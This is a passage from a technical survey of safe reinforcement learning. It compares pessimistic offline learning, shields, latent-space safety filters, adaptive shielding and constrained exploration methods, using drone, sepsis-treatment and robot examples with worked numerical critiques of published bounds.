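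The critic estimates the risk of continuing with the current policy, whereas a model-based shield evaluates risk assuming the agent will act as safely as possible from then on. The critic can therefore rate a harmless first step as dangerous if the policy is careless afterwards. But it does not need a model, a known graph or a list of unsafe states, and it works with continuous states.

### Pessimism about reward and cost together

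Amani and Yang, in *Doubly Pessimistic Algorithms for Strictly Safe Off-Policy Optimization* (2021), combine a high estimate of cost with a low estimate of value. Their algorithm, Safe-DPVI, works backwards through a task of H steps, as pessimistic value iteration does. At each step it keeps only the choices whose estimated cost, plus an allowance for error, is at most a limit τ, and picks the one with the highest lower bound on value. A designer must also supply a policy π₀ known to be safe, which the algorithm can always fall back on.

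If the allowances are valid, the learned policy is safe whatever the data cover. Its reward is another matter. Let Γ̄(s,a) be the larger of the two allowances, for cost and for value, and let τ₀ be the highest cost of π₀ in any state. The loss compared with the best safe policy π\* is at most

(2 + 2H/(τ − τ₀)) · max(Σ E_π\*[Γ̄], Σ E_π₀[Γ̄]).

The data must therefore cover both the best safe policy and the policy already known to be safe well. For pessimistic value iteration, the corresponding bound has a factor of 2 and involves only the optimal policy.

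The extra factor arises because the best safe policy may sit right at the limit, so its high cost estimate can exceed τ by up to 2Γ̄. Mixing in a share 2Γ̄/(τ − τ₀) of the known safe policy brings the estimate back under the limit, but each use of that policy can lose up to H. The factor is large if the known policy is not much safer than required. With H = 10, τ = 0.05 and τ₀ = 0.03, it is 1,002. The bound is then informative only if Γ̄ averages less than 0.001. With the previous section's Hoeffding half-width of 2.04/√n, that takes about 4.2 million records of each pair on the path.

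Amani and Yang call their constraint strict because it applies in every state and at every step, but it covers only the immediate cost. If the cost is the chance of a crash, a limit of 5% per step allows a 40% chance of crashing over ten steps, so a designer who wants 5% overall has to set τ at about 0.5%. The constraint also ignores later costs, so it could allow an action that leads to a state where every choice is dangerous. Keeping an agent out of such states is a large part of a shield's purpose, but Amani and Yang assume there are none, because they require π₀ to be safe everywhere.

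### Keeping whole trajectories inside the data

A sequence of familiar actions can also lead an agent to an unfamiliar state. A doctor may often give a certain dose, but repeating it for two days can put a patient in a condition that appears nowhere in the records. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, criticise CQL for restraining single actions but not the states they lead to. The criticism fits what happened to CQL's walker. They also claim that CQL can only imitate clinicians, which is too strong, since CQL often outperforms the policy that collected its data, including in their own results.

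OGSRL fits a tight boundary around the recorded state-action pairs and counts every step outside it. Using a model learned from the data, it then looks for the best treatment policy that keeps this count below a limit. The survival instinct imposes the same constraint implicitly, through a penalty rather than an explicit limit. Because the records may include unsafe treatment, OGSRL separately requires blood oxygen of at least 92% and urine output above a clinical minimum.

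Yan and colleagues tested OGSRL on records of 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis. Their mortality figures are model estimates and not patient outcomes.

| Policy | Average reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 73.5 | 6.3% |
| CQL | 93.3 | 4.9% |
| CQL with the boundary | 110.3 | 5.5% |
| Model-based, without the boundary | 7.7 | not available |
| Model-based, with the boundary (OGSRL) | 111.0 | 1.4% |

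The boundary had a very large effect on the model-based learner, which almost never agreed with the clinicians' decisions without it. Adding the boundary to CQL raised the reward but slightly raised estimated mortality, so staying closer to the data did not make every policy look safer.

The theory is less convincing. Yan and colleagues state that the learned region lies inside the true data region with probability 1 − δ if the number of samples exceeds sqrt(log(1/δ) / (2g)), where g is the difference between two coverage levels. For δ = 0.05 and g = 0.01, 13 samples would be enough, which is hard to believe for a region described by 13 patient measurements and two doses. Hoeffding's inequality would instead require log(1/δ) / (2g²) samples, or about 15,000.

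According to the OGSRL paper, it is infeasible in medicine for a shield to correct actions during treatment, so OGSRL restricts the policy before anyone uses it. If the model is wrong about a patient, nothing in OGSRL intervenes later.

### Filters that reject unfamiliar states

Some recent robots do check unfamiliarity while running. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced a filter, LatentSafe, for hazards that are hard to write down, such as spills. It uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short code and predicts how actions will change it. A classifier gives each code z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative for a failure, and the filter learns the safety value

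V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ · min(ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)),

where z′ is the predicted next code. This backup takes a minimum over time where an ordinary one adds up rewards, so later success cannot make up for a collision. If the task policy's next action would lead to a value near or below zero, the filter replaces it with the safest action it knows.

World models can wrongly predict harmless outcomes for actions missing from their training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, therefore treat an unfamiliar prediction as a failure. Their filter, UNISafe, measures familiarity by the disagreement between several predictors, as MOReL does. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the safety margin becomes negative even if the predicted state looks safe.

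The test used a simulated arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Two of the comparison methods learned the safety value with conservative losses, one from CQL and one from COMBO, a related method that uses a learned model.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| CQL-style penalty | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
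| COMBO-style penalty | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting noise as unfamiliarity | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

This is the most direct test of whether a conservative loss can replace a shield. The conservative losses did worse than a filter that made no allowance for uncertainty. One likely reason is that the data came from the task policy, so many of the familiar actions were unsafe. The comparison covers only one task, though, and CQL might have replaced more than 2% of the actions with a stronger penalty. COMBO's result suggests that intervening more often doesn't help if the replacement actions are no better.

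In the last row, the filter wrongly treats random variation in familiar situations as a sign of ignorance. This makes it too cautious, and it leaves more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold from held-out data with conformal prediction, which uses past scores to set a limit that new scores will rarely exceed. The resulting guarantee limits how often the filter raises false alarms in familiar situations, but not how often it misses hazards, as a robust shield's guarantee would. In a test with a simulated car and a region that no recorded run had entered, the calibrated filter correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When the threshold was raised slightly, it correctly classified only 43% of the unsafe states.

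UNISafe's test, like MOReL's, misses errors that all the predictors share. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone that made a simulated car travel 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe's score stayed low throughout the zone, and the car hit an obstacle. Their own filter compares each prediction with what the camera then shows. It uses the recent errors to set a radius around the next predicted state, and judges the action by the least safe state within that radius. With this filter the car avoided the obstacle, but the filter can widen the radius only after the model has been wrong. Their guarantee about how often the radius is too small assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which is doubtful when the ground has changed.

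### When a low value and a blocked action coincide

The drone example shows where these kinds of caution agree. Suppose the pilots have logged 20,000 flights in the original proportions, and the limit on risk is 5%. The table compares value pessimism, a high estimate of risk based only on counts, and a robust shield with the known graph. Both estimates use the same allowances as before.

| Route | Lower bound on value | High estimate of risk | Robust shield |
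|---|---|---|---|
| Round the buildings | 7.28, second choice | 4%, allowed | Allowed |
| Gap | 7.33, first choice | 13%, blocked | Blocked |
| Roofs, never tried | Lowest possible | 100%, blocked | Blocked |
| River, never tried | Lowest possible | 100%, blocked | Allowed |

All three methods avoid the roofs, where an action is both untried and possibly dangerous. The gap is dangerous but well recorded, so only an explicit estimate of harm rules it out. Only the shield with the graph allows the river. A risk estimate based on counts rejects it, as value pessimism does.

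If the pilots had never flown the gap, value pessimism would have sent the drone round the buildings, matching the shield's limit without being given it. The survival instinct depends on the pilots having kept to safe routes. A designer can check whether they did only by deciding which outcomes count as unsafe, and that is most of the work of writing a safety specification.

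## Whether new data lift the restriction

If an offline learner avoids flying through the gap, the 100 recorded flights through it are still available for someone to reanalyse later with a better method. A shield that guards an agent while it learns also affects which data are collected. If the shield blocks an action for lack of data, the agent collects no more data on that action, so the block can become permanent.

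In the drone example with θ = 0.2, the robust shield would allow the gap after about 200 more flights through it. But a drone that follows the shield never flies through the gap, so the count stays at 100 however often the drone goes round the buildings. Those 200 flights would also result in about 20 crashes. As Brorholt and colleagues note, a shield of this kind cannot distinguish an action that the data show to be risky from one whose estimate is still too rough to judge.

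Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by sampling every state-action pair from a simulator before training. Brorholt and colleagues instead study an agent that always starts from the same initial state and has to reach every other state by acting.

### A shield that updates during training

Their agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that revises its estimate of an action's value after each step. The shield starts with the known graph and no records. After every 1,000 episodes, it computes new intervals from all the agent's records and applies the robust test of Galesloot and colleagues again, with a 5% limit on the risk over the next 100 steps. If no action passes, the shield uses the same fallback, with a tolerance of 0.01. The default intervals come from an updating rule that needs fewer records than Hoeffding's inequality but does not guarantee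 that the intervals contain the true probabilities.

Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times in five simulated environments with 202 to 2,000 states. They compared the adaptive shield with a shield built from the true probabilities and with an unshielded agent that received a reward penalty for violations.

In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. The unshielded agent earned a reward of 9.57, but its final policy had a 40.1% chance of a violation in each episode. The agent with the adaptive shield earned 5.12 and had no violations. The loss of reward comes from the specification, since a 40.1% risk is far above its limit however accurate the shield's estimates are.

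The gravity environment rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, and later checkpoints are riskier. Without a shield, the agent earned a return of 30.35 and crashed in 99.2% of episodes. It earned 19.86 with a 4.5% risk under the shield that used the true probabilities, and 8.27 with a 3.9% risk under the adaptive shield. The two shields were about equally safe, so most of the difference in return comes from having to learn the probabilities.

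The timing of the updates also matters. Each cell in the table gives the final policy's return and its chance of a violation. In the crossroads result, the return was 5.12 and the chance of a violation was 0.0% in every row.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94 at 12.9% | −10.74 at 9.7% | 78.71 at 5.4% | −2.32 at 0.0% |
| 500 | 14.99 at 10.5% | −10.46 at 11.0% | 84.78 at 4.1% | 2.95 at 1.9% |
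| 1,000 | 14.89 at 8.3% | 5.27 at 4.5% | 57.05 at 3.6% | 8.27 at 3.9% |
| 1,500 | 14.81 at 7.8% | 6.17 at 3.7% | 54.40 at 3.6% | 11.02 at 3.5% |
| 2,000 | 14.72 at 7.0% | 6.06 at 4.0% | 57.93 at 3.6% | 12.92 at 8.2% |

Frequent updates let the shield use new data sooner, but they led to much lower returns in gravity and in antlion, where an ant has to get round a predator. The feedback problem probably explains this. Before the first update, the shield mostly relies on its fallback, so the agent can explore widely. An early update ends this period while the records still cover only a few routes. In sinkholes, where the agent seeks several goals and avoids holes, frequent updates led to higher returns, and Brorholt and colleagues found no delay that suited every environment.

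A shorter lookahead makes the shield more permissive without new data, but only because the shield then ignores later risks. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road at the crossroads and faced the same 40.1% risk as without a shield. In gravity, shortening the lookahead from 200 steps to six raised the return from 1.24 to 24.61, but it also raised the risk from 1.5% to 47.1%.

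### Why the robust shield was not always safer

In the aircraft environment, the agent has to keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. The default robust shield ended with an 8.3% risk, above the 5% limit, and the robust shields did not produce the safest policies. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds an imperfect route and follows it often, which narrows the route's intervals. The route then looks safer than alternatives with few records, so the shield later keeps the agent on it. For most decisions here, the shield used its fallback, which picks the action with the best worst case whether or not that action meets the limit.

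A small example shows how the error can last. Suppose that route A is safe 92% of the time and has 10,000 records, while route B is safe 96% of the time and has 100. With a half-width of 1.5/√n and frequencies that match the true probabilities, the intervals are:

| Route | Worst case | Best case | Robust shield | Optimistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.905 | 0.935 | Allowed by the fallback | Blocked |
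| B | 0.81 | 1 | Blocked | Allowed |

Neither route passes the robust test for θ = 0.05, so the fallback picks A, the more dangerous one. Each further flight narrows A's interval but leaves B's unchanged. The optimistic shield, which tests the best case, blocks A and sends the agent along B, where it collects the missing data.

Optimism can also be harmful. If nobody had flown over the roofs, an optimistic shield would allow that route until the route's best-case success rate fell below 0.95. At the true success rate of 60%, that would take about 19 flights, including seven or eight crashes. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making the safety requirement stricter, but they have not tested this.

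A shield that uses single estimated probabilities instead of worst-case ones can also trap an agent. In one antlion run, such a shield almost never let the agent leave the area around the start. Its estimates in effect add nine imaginary records of every possible outcome to the data, which may have made slips towards the predator look far more common than they were.

### Exploring outside the shield

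To keep collecting data, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent take a random action on 5% of its steps, chosen from all actions, including those the shield forbids. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. This made no difference in some environments, where the first route was good enough, but in antlion and gravity it kept the agent from finding better routes.

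However, the shield no longer covers all of training, since the agent takes an average of five unshielded actions in a 100-step episode. In most environments, the adaptive shield still led to about as many violations during training as the true-model shield, but this is an experimental result, and no theorem limits the risk of the random steps.

Random exploration is also an inefficient way to collect missing data about a particular action. If the drone at the depot chose randomly among four routes on 5% of flights, it would go through the gap about once in 80 flights. Collecting the missing 200 records would take about 16,000 flights. During those flights, the drone would also go over the roofs about 200 times, and the two routes together would cause about 100 crashes. Brorholt and colleagues propose favouring actions with few records, but the drone would then initially favour the route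 over the roofs.

### Inferring safety from similar states

An agent can learn about an action without trying it if similar states behave similarly. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) turns this assumption into an algorithm, SafeMDP. Actions have no random outcomes, and the agent knows where each one leads. It does not know the safety measure f(s), such as the clearance from an obstacle, which must stay above a limit f_min. The agent can take noisy measurements of f in the states it visits. It also knows a constant L such that the values of f at any two states differ by at most L times the distance d between them.

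Starting from a set S of states known to be safe, the algorithm may add a state s only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Some state s′ in S is safe enough to vouch for s, meaning that f(s′) − ε − L·d(s,s′) > f_min, where ε is the measurement accuracy.
- The agent can reach s in one step from S.
- The agent can return from s to S, passing only through states that meet the condition on f.

Repeating this until nothing new qualifies gives the reachable safe set, which is the largest set any algorithm could certify without visiting unsafe states. The requirement of a way back follows *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which defines safety as being able to return. The paper also notes that most physical systems would break before an ordinary algorithm had explored them.

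Suppose f is 1 at the starting point, f_min is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and L is 0.1 per metre. The agent can then certify states less than 4 metres away. If f turns out to be 0.9 at a point 3 metres along a corridor, the safe set extends to almost 6 metres from the starting point. If f drops to 0.6 at the edge of the set, the agent cannot use that point to certify anything beyond it. The agent can therefore never certify a safe area on the far side of a dangerous strip, however accurately it measures everything on its own side.

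Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and finds the whole reachable safe set, to within accuracy ε, after a finite number of measurements. The theorem relies on a Gaussian process model of how smoothly f varies. If the terrain contains a cliff more abrupt than the model allows, the guarantee no longer holds.

The researchers tested SafeMDP on a 120-by-70-metre map of Martian terrain, where a simulated rover had to avoid steep climbs. Within 525 iterations, it explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe climb. A version that did not check whether the rover could return soon got stuck. Another version, which did not seek measurements that would enlarge the safe set, stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area. The researchers used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem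 requires, with a half-width of about 1.4 standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity falls below the lower limit of such an interval about 8% of the time, so the experiment supports the method with these settings but does not test the theorem's guarantee.

More recent work links states in other ways. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng and colleagues, 2025), an expert writes a model with unknown parameters, and the shield becomes more permissive as the agent learns about them. For example, if the drone's risk in the yard and in the gap depended on the same unknown wind speed, flights across the yard could help to certify the gap. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) enlarges an initial set that the designer assumes is safe. The method proposes each new set from one batch of data and certifies it with another,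 so that lucky results in the search don't also count as evidence of safety.

### Letting the data decide which states are alike

Turchetta and colleagues' method requires a known measure of distance. Automata learning instead merges states with similar futures. It builds a model with a limited number of states from recorded sequences. After a merge, an accident in one state can lead the shield to block the same action in another before the agent has tried it there.

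In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) start from a tree of everything the agent has done. The standard algorithm merges two states unless the records contradict the merger, so it merges too readily when there are few records. Their version also requires the two states to share a long enough recorded continuation. The shield treats an action with no recorded outcome as safe, because blocking such actions would prevent the exploration the agent needs.

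In all seven of their tests, this shield had the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour. In a car-racing task, it cut them by about 77% compared with learning without a shield. But in a grid world with two robots, it reduced accidents only from 6,996 to 5,623. The final controller there was also worse, with a mean reward of 0.07 instead of 0.37 and safe behaviour in 73% of episodes instead of 80%. The researchers suspect that the shield generalised too far and blocked useful actions.

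Waga and colleagues' safety theorem applies once the learned model reproduces the real system's behaviour, but they acknowledge that the shield may prevent the agent from collecting the data needed to learn such a model. They argue that the shield is still safe in the limit if the agent eventually explores every action the shield allows and the episodes are long enough. Dangerous actions would then be blocked, but a safe action blocked by a mistaken merger may stay blocked. The method also assumes that the agent's and the environment's actions together determine the outcome.

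Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, allow random outcomes and merge states if statistical tests find no significant difference between their futures. When there are few records, that is weak evidence that the states are equivalent. A designer also has to specify which observations matter for safety, and two states that differ only in something left out will look the same.

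Their shield treats untried actions differently once training ends. During training, it assumes that such an action leaves the agent where it was, and therefore no less safe. The final shield assumes that the same action is certain to cause a violation. In the drone example, the shield would allow the roofs during training until crashes appeared in the records. If nobody had tried the roofs by the end of training, it would forbid them permanently.

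Tappler and colleagues ran the method on 24 slippery grid worlds. On zigzag paths between pits, shielding made no difference in the three smallest worlds. In the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, half as many as unshielded agents needed. In the two largest worlds, unshielded agents did not reach it consistently even after 30,000 episodes. In another set of worlds, where the pits were farther from the best routes, the shield had almost no effect.

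### Spending a limited amount of risk

If the specification limits average risk, an agent can occasionally try a doubtful action without exceeding the limit. The budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allows this. With the earlier Clopper–Pearson figures, crossing the yard has a worst-case risk of 3.7%, which leaves 1.3 percentage points of a 5% limit unused. The drone could take an unknown route, with a worst-case risk of 100%, on about one flight in 74. Each trial would add a record, so the next shield could be less restrictive.

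*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that this kind of exploration can eventually find the best safe policy. A constrained MDP has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected cost of each episode must not exceed a limit τ. The paper's algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a policy π₀ whose expected cost is known to be below τ, and follows it until a pessimistic (high) estimate of its cost is low enough. From then on, the algorithm chooses the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those whose pessimistic estimate of cost is at most τ.

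Optimism about reward draws the agent towards actions with few records, while pessimism about cost limits how often it takes them. Over K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the total loss of reward is at most of order

H³/(τ − c₀) · √(S³AK),

ignoring logarithms and terms that matter less as K grows. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks to zero, and with high probability no episode's policy exceeds the cost limit. The term τ − c₀ is the slack that pays for exploration, so a known policy that is barely safe makes learning slow.

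The bound is very loose at ordinary problem sizes. With ten steps, 25 states, four actions and a slack of 0.02, it guarantees nothing until about 1.6 trillion episodes, even if the hidden constant is 1. "Zero violation" also refers to expected cost, so if the cost is a crash, a policy with an acceptable average cost can still destroy the drone on any particular flight.

Most such methods need a safe policy to start from. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this is because the agent knows nothing about the environment at the beginning. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that without a safe starting policy, there may be no policy that passes the pessimistic test early on. OptPess-LP has a companion algorithm for the case where a safe policy exists but is unknown. It keeps the total violation below a fixed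 amount however long the agent runs, but cannot keep it at zero.

StepMix, from Li, Huang and colleagues' *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023), mixes a baseline policy with an optimistic one so that expected performance stays above a threshold in every episode. The baseline can come from offline data, with similar guarantees if the dataset is large enough.

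For single decisions, *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (2026) extends the method of Sentenac and colleagues, which uses past gains to offset losses from exploration, to actions that share features. *Mind the Gap*, by Xu, Xu and colleagues, gives each episode its own exploration budget and varies which part of the episode is used to explore. Under their assumptions, safety makes learning less efficient by only a constant factor.

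These budgets measure reward, which an agent can lose and later regain. They suit a shop testing prices better than a delivery drone that might hit somebody, because extra reward from earlier deliveries does not make up for an injury.

### Actions that only a trial can settle

A shield that must almost never allow an unsafe action must also refuse an untried safe action, unless other evidence shows that it is safe. More data on other actions help only if they are informative about the untried one, as they are when similar states behave similarly. Otherwise, someone has to accept the risk of trying the action or give it up.

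A trial can have a fixed limit, however. Suppose an operator tests a new drone route, abandons it after the first crash and approves it after 59 flights without one. A route with a crash risk of 5% or more passes this test less than 5% of the time, and the test destroys at most one drone. But a route with a 2% risk, which the specification allows, fails about 70% of the time. A test that tolerated some crashes would reject fewer acceptable routes but destroy more drones.

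*Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020) studies this trade-off for single decisions. Its algorithm identifies every unsafe option after a finite expected number of trials, and the number of unsafe trials depends on how many safe options the designer is willing to discard by mistake. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) extends the approach to MDPs in which a safe action must never cause harm. One harmful outcome is therefore enough to rule an action out, but the agent still has to experience that outcome.
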